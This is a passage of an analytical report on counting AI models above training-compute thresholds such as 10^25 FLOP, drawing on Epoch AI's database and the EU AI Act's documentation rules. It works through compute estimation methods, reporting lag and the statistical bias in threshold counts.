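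The list is probably missing many models. Epoch AI estimated that developers announced about two models above 10^25 FLOP each month during 2024. Even at that pace, they would have added about 34 models in 17 months, which would double the list. This figure is a rough guide to how many models the list may be missing, not a count of them.

A more recent figure has to come from the database itself. Filtering the file for models with a compute estimate above 10^25 FLOP would miss those without an estimate, which made up about a quarter of the mid-2025 list. Two fields in a March 2026 copy on DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, could help. One marks models that Epoch estimates to be over 10^25 FLOP, and the other marks models that may be. Epoch's guide describes the field for 10^23 FLOP but neither of these, so a user should compare the marked models with the mid-2025 list before relying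 on them.

The totals on DataHub cannot be used as model counts. The site gives about 3,600 entries for the large-scale subset and over 21,000 for all models, but Epoch's whole database had only 3,545 models three months later. DataHub most likely counted lines of text, since the notes on a single model can run over several lines.

### Three figures for 2020

Epoch AI's pages contain three different counts of models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020. Rahman and colleagues give 11 in their article's summary and two in the main text. Epoch AI's page from October 2024 has five.

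The counts of two and five are compatible because the first covers only models released in 2020 and the second is cumulative. The two from 2020 would be Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3. DeepMind's two Go-playing systems from 2017 bring the total to four. The fifth is probably an older model that Epoch either added or gave a higher compute estimate between April and October 2024.

The figure of 11 fits neither definition. It may be the cumulative total for the end of 2021, attached to the wrong year. The October page has 32 models by the end of 2022, and Rahman and colleagues counted 21 released during 2022, which leaves 11 from earlier years. But this calculation combines two versions of the database that are six months apart, so the match could be a coincidence.

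The growth rate depends heavily on the starting count. Between the end of 2020 and the end of March 2024, the total grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year if it rose from 11 models to 81, or about 2.5 a year if it rose from 4 to 81. Growth since 2020 is best calculated from cumulative counts in the same copy of the database for both dates.

### Why recent years look thin

A database always has fewer models for the last year or two than it will eventually have. This reporting lag builds up in stages, because developers release a model some time after they finish training it, and Epoch then has to find it. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones may take months. The compute estimate can come later still. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff may leave it blank until they have had time to work it out.

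The count of notable models lags further because smaller models need time to collect enough citations to qualify. This lag removes more small models than large ones from recent years, so the newest models look larger on average than they are.

Reporting lag also changes the counts for years that seem complete. Epoch adds entries almost daily, and some of them are older models, so a 2026 copy of the database can list more models released in 2023 than a 2024 copy.

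In its May 2025 data, Epoch AI found that the annual number of notable models with known training compute had fallen slightly since 2021. To see whether the fall was real, it checked a copy of the database from a year earlier. That copy also showed a fall, but it began in an earlier year. If developers had released fewer models, the fall should have begun in the same year in both copies. Instead, it began later in the newer copy, after the database had filled in, which points to reporting lag.

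The comparison does not show that lag explains the whole fall, and Epoch accepts that part of it could be real. Leading developers have also become less open about training. A copy of the data from a year later will include estimates that staff had not yet made, but estimates that depend on unpublished details may never appear.

Someone who has saved two dated copies can make a rough correction. Suppose a copy from mid-2025 lists 60 models above 10^23 FLOP released in 2024, and a copy from mid-2026 lists 90 for the same year. The earlier copy then had two-thirds of the later count. If the later copy lists 80 models released in 2025, and that count is also two-thirds complete, it should rise to about 120 within a year. This assumes that Epoch searched equally hard in both periods, which may not hold if a major source such as Papers With Code closes.

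## Estimating training compute when developers do not disclose it

Most developers of the largest models don't say how much compute they used to train them. Anyone counting models above a threshold therefore has to estimate each model's compute from other facts, such as its size, the chips that trained it, the cost of the run or its test scores. Some of these facts allow a fairly precise calculation, while others support only a judgment that the model is probably above the threshold. The methods below are ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

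### Figures from the developer

Inflection AI reported in its announcement of Inflection-2 that training took 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI uses that figure unchanged. Other reported figures may need converting. Some developers report compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Others count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas *Estimation*, a chapter of Epoch AI's database guide, counts them as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do when they state speeds.

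Some developers disclose a model's training compute only as a ratio to another model's. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, and xAI said that Grok-3 used about 15 times as much as Grok-2. The accuracy of an estimate based on such a ratio depends on the figure for the other model, which for GPT-4 is itself an outsider's estimate.

### Parameters and training data

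If the developer gives the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, the usual formula for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

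Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

According to *Compute-intensive models*, a public copy of part of Epoch AI's database, Meta's paper gives the same total. Epoch prefers this method to starting from the hardware because it needs fewer assumptions.

D counts a token each time the model processes it, including repeats. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives the example of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 61 billion tokens 164 times over. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and training took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using 61 billion for D would give an estimate below 10^21 FLOP.

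For mixture-of-experts models, P should include only the parameters that are active for each token. These models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them per token. Developers often advertise the total parameter count, which is larger. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The correct result is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is 15 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

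Small models can also need a correction. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and looking up a list takes no arithmetic. For the original transformer of 2017, which had 213 million parameters, Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula gives a higher figure, 9.6 × 10^18, mainly because it treats the vocabulary lists like any other parameters. The difference is negligible for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but it can matter for models with about a billion parameters, many of which are close to 10^23 FLOP.

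The formula also ignores the operations that relate each token to the others in the same text, which make up a small share of the total compute unless the texts are very long. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts the formula for some dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Every modern language model meets that condition. In the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite, Kaplan and colleagues instead compare a twelfth of the number of tokens with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters, so the wording in the guidelines is probably a mistake.

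Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. Generating an attempt at a problem takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter per token, and training on the attempt takes another six. A model with 40 billion active parameters that generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them therefore uses about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Few developers publish how many tokens their models generate during reinforcement learning, so most estimates based on parameters and data cover only pre-training.

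### Chips and training time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of training in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve.

OpenAI has published none of these for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that point to about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. The Commission's annex uses a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s for the A100. With 95 days, or 8.2 × 10^6 seconds, and a utilisation of 34%, the result is:

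25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's estimate only because it assumes 34% utilisation. Any utilisation from 30% to 50% would be reasonable, and combining that range with the uncertainty about the number of days gives estimates from 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The 90% interval in *Compute-intensive models* is wider, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, because the leaked numbers could also be wrong.

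Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the wait tends to grow with cluster size. Measurements from large training runs in Epoch AI's older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, range from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. NVIDIA reported 41% to 42% for Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. The current guide gives 30% to 50% as typical.

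Using the wrong peak speed for a chip also causes mistakes. A chip runs faster when it handles numbers in a less precise format, so the estimate has to use the speed for the format the developer chose. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the format, the possible speeds differed by a factor of four. Nvidia's data sheets also list a higher speed that applies only when many of the numbers are zero, and ordinary training doesn't reach it.

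One of the Commission's examples shows why a second method is worth trying. The annex puts a language model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated from 370,000 hours on H100 chips (the generation after the A100), assuming 50% utilisation. According to the formula for parameters and data, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. None of the other language models in the annex was trained on more than 36 trillion. The utilisation was probably far below 50%, or the reported hours included other work. With 36 trillion tokens, the model would have used about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure.

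The evidence for Grok-3 is better than for GPT-4 because xAI has talked publicly about its cluster. *Compute-intensive models* estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time on 100,000 H100s and xAI's statements about earlier models. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need about 136 days, which is plausible. Multiplying the Grok-2 estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP by 15, the ratio of Grok-3's compute to Grok-2's, gives a similar figure of about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, this isn't independent confirmation, because the Grok-2 estimate draws on the comparison with Grok-3.

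### The cost of the training run

If only the cost is known, the price of renting chips turns it into chip-hours, and the rest is the hardware method:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × H × U

Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, one dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. At that rate, $20 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and $90 million buys 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI's range is wider, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, but all of it is above 10^25, so even a vague cost figure is enough to count the model as above the threshold.

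Epoch estimated Mistral Large's training compute the same way, using a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company. The result was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The main risk with this method is using the wrong cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who mistook a developer's research compute budget for the cost of its final training runs could overestimate the models' training compute tenfold.

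### Benchmark scores

For several closed models, the only public numbers are test scores. Among similar models, those trained with more compute tend to score higher, so one can fit a curve to models with known compute and read it backwards. This is called benchmark imputation. Epoch AI did it in four steps:

1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), both for models with known compute and for the models in question.
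2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the models with known compute. Scores start near the level of guessing, rise as compute grows, and flatten out near the maximum.
3. Use each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

A sigmoid for one benchmark can have this form:

score = a + (b − a) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

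Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, a is the score from guessing, b is the maximum score, m is the point where the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. Solving for x gives:

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − a) ÷ (b − score))

For a hypothetical benchmark with four answer options, a is 25% and b is 100%. If the fit gives m = 24 and k = 1.5, a score of 88% corresponds to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and 90% to about 1.8 × 10^25. The same two-point difference matters much more at higher scores, where 95% corresponds to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP and 97% to 1.3 × 10^26. A benchmark is therefore of little use for estimating compute once the best models score close to its maximum.

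Epoch's figure for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is the median of estimates like these. Using the median limits the influence of any one benchmark on which a model does unusually well, for instance because its developer trained it for that kind of question. In a test on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less compute, so a curve that includes older, less efficient reference models overestimates the training compute of a new one. Epoch therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it judged that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably even more efficient.

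That restriction works for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of three in a year, a curve fitted to last year's models would give estimates three times too high for this year's. The estimates drift upwards unless someone keeps adding recent models with known compute, and fewer leading developers disclose it. For this reason, Epoch didn't impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025. It seems to have made an exception for GPT-4.5, released the same month, which is listed among the imputed models at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

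The method also fails for reasoning models such as o1, for a different reason. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses compute after training. A curve fitted to models that answer immediately would therefore overestimate the training compute of reasoning models. Epoch didn't use imputation for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method that produced many of the 2024 figures no longer suits them.

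Epoch AI warns against using imputed compute figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because imputing them already required an assumption about that relationship. A database field records how Epoch estimated each figure, so users can filter out the imputed ones.

### Quality and resources

When a model's training compute cannot be calculated, Epoch AI judges whether the model is above 10^25 FLOP without estimating a figure. Epoch considers whether the model is at least as good as one believed to be near or above that threshold, and whether the developer had enough chips to reach it.

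Epoch places o1 above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the hardware for a run of that size. Epoch thinks the smaller versions, such as o1-mini, are probably below the threshold. It similarly judged Google DeepMind's Veo 2 by comparing it with Meta's Movie Gen. For image models, it used Stable Diffusion 3, trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, as the reference. Recraft V3 was near the top of the image leaderboards in mid-2025, but Epoch left it out because its developer was unlikely to have had the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run.

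Epoch included GPT-4.1 because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by the time it released GPT-4.1. These reasons are weaker than they look, because a better model can take less compute to train. Transformer reports that, according to Epoch, GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. It also quotes Epoch analyst Josh You as believing that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.1 could therefore have used much less compute than GPT-4.5, but it may still belong on the list because the figure for GPT-4.5 is more than six times the threshold.

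A developer's resources are better evidence that a model is below a compute threshold than that it is above one. A company with 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 146 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a model it trained in two months would be below that threshold. This test can't rule out models from the largest companies. One estimate is that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If they were all H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 14 hours at the same utilisation.

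Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, including OpenAI. These estimates can help set an upper limit on the compute used in a training run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, capacity estimates are useful mainly for smaller companies, but fewer such estimates exist for them.

### The 33 models sorted by evidence

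Epoch AI labels each model on its mid-2025 list as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The table sorts the models by label and by the main evidence behind them.

| Main evidence | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's figure or ratio | Inflection-2 | Inflection-2.5 | |
| Parameters and data | Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra | Aramco Metabrain | |
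| Chips and time | Grok-2, Grok-3 | GPT-4 | |
| Cost | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large | |
| Benchmark scores | | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | |
| Benchmark scores and hardware together | | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 | |
| Related models, with a figure | | | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Quality and resources, no figure | | | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
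| **Total** | **9** | **14** | **10** |

Even in the high-precision group, some estimates rest on speculative inputs. For ByteDance's Doubao-pro, the calculation uses 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens, both of which *Compute-intensive models* marks as speculative. The token count comes from a report that the company had 500 terabytes of data and used about a tenth of it. For GLM-4, Zhipu disclosed 10 trillion tokens but no parameter count, so the calculation uses 200 billion, a guess based on an unsourced outside estimate. With 10 trillion tokens, the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if it has more than about 167 billion parameters, and an earlier model in the same family had 130 billion.

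The database itself gives these two lower ratings, "Speculative" for Doubao-pro and "Likely" for GLM-4. Each record has a single rating for training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a poor rating because its dataset size is unknown. The notes on each model are a better guide to the reliability of a particular figure.

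The evidence is also getting worse over time. By release date, 21 of the 33 models came out in 2023 and 2024, and three of those are speculative. Of the 11 released in the first half of 2025, seven are speculative. (The remaining model is the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch's projection has 24 models by the end of 2024, so it must have included or dated some models differently.)

### What developers still publish

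Developers who release their weights generally provide the best information. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloadable model, so estimating its training compute requires only one more number, the amount of training data, which many of these developers state. Meta and NVIDIA stated it for their models on Epoch AI's list. DeepSeek and Alibaba published enough about DeepSeek-V2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, all below 10^25 FLOP, for Epoch AI to use these models as reference points in its benchmark work. Huawei disclosed the parameter count and the amount of training data for Pangu Ultra.

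OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch had no compute figure from the developer for any of those 19. The most useful disclosures were offhand remarks, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement in a blog post that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. At the prices assumed above, training with the imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $51 million, which is consistent with his statement.

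For later models, people can disagree even about the order of magnitude. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI might have completed a 10^27 FLOP run by late 2025, a figure it calls dubious, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. For GPT-5, the article gives only the comparison with GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was also catching up with pre-training compute, according to the article. An estimate from parameters and pre-training data, which used to cover nearly all the compute, may now leave out a large part of it.

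No closed frontier model released in 2026 appears to have a public compute estimate with a stated method. Anyone who needs a figure should check the current copy of Epoch's database and its notes on how Epoch obtained the figure. Regulators and researchers who only need to know whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can often be confident without a figure, because a leading model from a company with hundreds of thousands of chips is very unlikely to be below that threshold. This argument is much weaker for higher thresholds, such as 10^26 or 10^27.

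### What providers must tell the AI Office

The AI Office can obtain much better information than the public. Annex XI of the AI Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, requires a provider's technical documentation to state the computational resources used for training, for example as a number of FLOP. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, provide a form for this documentation. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it has to show compliance in another way. The form specifies a different level of detail for each recipient:

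| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range in months | Nothing |

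With these entries, the AI Office can calculate the compute from parameters and data and again from the chip-days, then compare both results with the provider's figure. A national authority cannot do this. It may be unable to tell whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP, because 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 both round to the same power of ten.

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions, method and remaining uncertainty. A reported 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean anything from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still far more precise than most outside estimates. Providers and Epoch both count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so their figures are comparable in that respect.

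The AI Office receives these forms only if it requests them, and it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for what it strictly needs. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty. For many models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office may therefore have to rely on public model cards and papers.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, five days before the date Help Net Security gave. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office must protect trade secrets in the replies. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation, but the code does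 not require providers to publish their training compute.

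## How errors near the threshold change the count

Epoch AI's total of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on estimates close to the threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, nine are within a factor of two of the threshold, and errors of that size are common. The list probably includes some models below 10^25 FLOP and omits some above it.

### A test of the benchmark estimates

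Epoch AI used a leave-one-out test to check its method for estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It removed a model with known compute from the data, fitted the curves to the remaining models, and used those curves to estimate the removed model's compute. In one round it removed all three Llama 3 models.

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
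| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, removed alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B, removed with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B, removed with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
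| Llama 3.1 405B, removed with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The large error on DeepSeek-V2 raises that average, and the median error is a factor of 1.9.

The estimates put Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP, but both used less. This raises the count of models above the threshold from one to three, out of the six tested.

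Five of the seven estimates are too high, and taken together they are too high by a factor of about 1.4. Seven results are too few to tell whether the method tends to overestimate. If it does, the effect on Epoch's list is small. Seven models on the list have figures based mainly on benchmark scores, and the lowest of these, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are both at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing all seven figures by 1.4 would leave every model above the threshold. Dividing them by 2.2 would remove those two and put GPT-4 Turbo exactly at the threshold.

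The choice of reference models can change an estimate substantially. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B rose from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when Epoch also removed the two smaller Llama models from the data. Errors for closed models may be larger than in this test, because all the test models have downloadable weights and closed models may differ from them in training efficiency.

### Errors that remain after disclosure

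Better disclosure reduces the errors but does not remove them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two main ways of calculating compute for 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The result from chips and training time differed from the result from parameters and data by a factor of about 1.4.

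If the parameter method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and the hardware method gives 1.4 times as much, or 1.2 × 10^25, the two results are on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean, which here is 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Differences within one method can be much smaller. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the short formula.

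Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size acceptable, because regulators set thresholds at whole orders of magnitude and even doubling a 2 × 10^25 estimate only makes it 4 × 10^25. This is a good argument for models far from a threshold, but not for a total, which changes only when errors move models close to the threshold across it.

Official figures would leave some of the same doubt, because the European Commission allows providers a 30% margin. A model reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below 10^25. Six models on Epoch's list have estimates in that range: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Aramco Metabrain, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4.

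Inflection-2.5 is the most doubtful of the six, because Epoch estimated its training compute at only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate is based on GPT-4's compute and would reach 10^25 only if GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch listed the model anyway because it outperforms Inflection-2, but more efficient training could also explain the improvement.

### Halving and doubling the estimates

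A quick way to test a count is to multiply or divide every estimate by the same factor and count again. The table does this for the 25 models with a numerical estimate and keeps the other eight on the list.

| Change to every estimate | Models removed | Models left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 |
| Divided by 1.4 | 6 | 27 |
| Divided by 2 | 9 | 24 |
| Divided by 3 | 13 | 20 |

Dividing the estimates by three also puts Grok-2 exactly at the threshold. Halving them removes nine models, four of which (Inflection-2, GLM-4, Nemotron-4 340B and Pangu Ultra) are labeled "high-precision". The estimate for Nemotron-4 340B is unlikely to be off by a factor of two, because NVIDIA published the model's parameters and training data. Halving only the estimates with weaker labels removes five models and leaves 28.

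Doubling the estimates would put Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3 70B and Meta's video model Movie Gen above the threshold. An unknown share of Epoch's 22 undecided models would also cross it. Some of the 22 have no estimate to double, so this test cannot give an upper limit on the count.

The estimates are very unlikely to all be wrong by the same factor in the same direction, but the test is still useful for models that share a source of error. If the benchmark curves are wrong, all the figures based on them move together. Revising the estimate for GPT-4 would also change the one for Inflection-2.5.

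### Giving each model a probability

A simple count gives a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP the same weight as one estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, although the first is only slightly more likely than not to be above the 10^25 threshold. Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold instead gives the expected number of models above it.

This requires an assumption about the errors. Errors in compute estimates multiply the true figure, so a common choice is a log-normal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the error factor follows a bell curve. The probability that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP is then:

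P = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ 10^25) ÷ s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to an s of about 1, because ln(2.2) is 0.79 and the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations. When s is 1, about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth.

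A model with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute then has a 54% chance of being above the 10^25 threshold. The chance is 68% at 1.6 × 10^25 and 90% at 3.6 × 10^25. The table gives the results for all 25 models with a compute estimate.

| Estimate (FLOP) | Models | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Expected number above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 | 50% to 57% | 3.2 |
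| 1.6 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 | 68% to 72% | 2.1 |
| 2.1 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 | 77% to 82% | 3.1 |
| 3.0 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 6 | 86% to 91% | 5.4 |
| 5.0 to 6.4 × 10^25 | 4 | 95% to 97% | 3.8 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | Over 99% | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **25** | | **19.6** |

For the eight models without a compute figure, the probability of exceeding the threshold is a judgment. I think 90% each is reasonable, because they come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had ample hardware. This adds 7.2 to the expected count, bringing it to about 27 for the whole list, six fewer than Epoch's 33.

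The gap arises because the list counts each model that is more likely than not to be above the threshold as one, and each undecided model as zero. If each of the 22 undecided models had a 28% chance of being above the threshold, they would add about six and bring the total back to 33. Epoch believes they are below it, so their chances should be under 50%, but no one has published a probability for each. With chances of 10% to 30%, the total would be between 29 and 33. Epoch's figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the models it knew about, even though several models on its list probably do not belong there.

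Using a single value of s is crude, because Epoch AI knows far more about Llama 3.1 405B than about Claude Opus 4. Setting s to 0.3 for the nine high-precision models raises the total for the 25 models from 19.6 to 20.5. A more pessimistic version uses the 90% intervals from Epoch's database, which correspond to s values of about 0.7 for high-precision models, 1.4 for low-precision models and 2.1 for speculative ones. This gives a total of 19.0. The total changes little because the models near the threshold have a chance close to 50% of exceeding it under any of these assumptions.

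If the errors are independent, about 17 to 23 of these 25 models are truly above the threshold (90% range). Shared errors, such as those in the benchmark curves, widen this range.

### Why random errors inflate a count

Even if estimates of training compute are as likely to be too high as too low, the count of models above a high threshold tends to be too high. There are usually more models just below the threshold than just above it, so more are likely to be wrongly included than wrongly left out.

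Suppose 100 models are truly above a threshold, and the number of models above any level falls by a factor of about five for each order of magnitude. About 62 models would then lie between half the threshold and the threshold, and 38 between the threshold and twice that amount. Now suppose half of the compute estimates are too high by a factor of two and the other half too low by the same factor. About 31 models would be wrongly included and 19 wrongly excluded, so the count would be 112 instead of 100.

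Astronomers call this Eddington bias. When they count stars brighter than some limit, measurement errors push more faint stars above the limit than bright stars below it.

The size of the bias follows from two assumptions. The first is that the true number of models above x FLOP falls as a power of x:

N(x) = K × x^(−a)

K is a constant, and a measures how steeply the number falls. The second assumption is that each estimate equals the true compute times e^u, where u follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. A model's estimate exceeds the threshold T when its true compute exceeds T ÷ e^u. For a given u, the number of such models is:

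N(T ÷ e^u) = N(T) × e^(a × u)

The last step is to average over all values of u. For a bell curve, the average of e^(a × u) is e^(a² × s² ÷ 2), so:

estimated count = true count × e^(a² × s² ÷ 2)

Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 show 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and four above 10^25. The drop from 54 to 19 gives a = 0.45, and the drop from 19 to four gives a = 0.68. Epoch's list supports the higher value, because 25 of its models have estimates of at least 10^25 FLOP and 16 have estimates of at least 2 × 10^25, which gives a = 0.64.

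The next table shows how much a count would be inflated. These percentages are new calculations from the published data, and neither Epoch nor Kumar and Manning report them.

| Spread of errors (s) | Typical case | Inflation with a = 0.45 | Inflation with a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Well-documented models | 1% | 2% |
| 0.8 | The seven results of Epoch's test | 7% | 17% |
| 1.0 | An average error of a factor of 2.2 | 11% | 28% |
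| 1.4 | Errors of up to a factor of 10 | 22% | 62% |

At 10^25 FLOP, with a at 0.7 and s at 1, the count is about 28% too high. The value of a is uncertain because it depends on only four models above the threshold. With three models, the count would be 38% too high, and with six it would be 13% too high. The error grows with the square of s, so better estimates reduce it quickly. If providers' own figures were accurate to within the Commission's 30%, a count based on them would be less than 1% too high.

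Dividing the 25 models with a figure by 1.28 gives about 20. This happens to match the 19.6 from the probabilities, but the 19.6 covers only models on the list, while the 20 also includes models that are truly above the threshold but have estimates below it. The two corrections should not be applied one after the other.

The bias also affects the chance that an individual model exceeds the threshold. The earlier calculation assumed that a model's true compute was as likely to be above its estimate as below it. Because there are more smaller models than larger ones, an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is more likely to belong to a smaller model whose compute was overestimated than to a larger one whose compute was underestimated. With a at 0.7 and s at 1, the chance that a model with this estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP falls from 54% to 27%.

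### When the count is too low instead

The formula assumes that every model has a training compute estimate and that the count includes every model whose estimate is above the threshold. Actual counts differ from this in ways that can reverse the bias.

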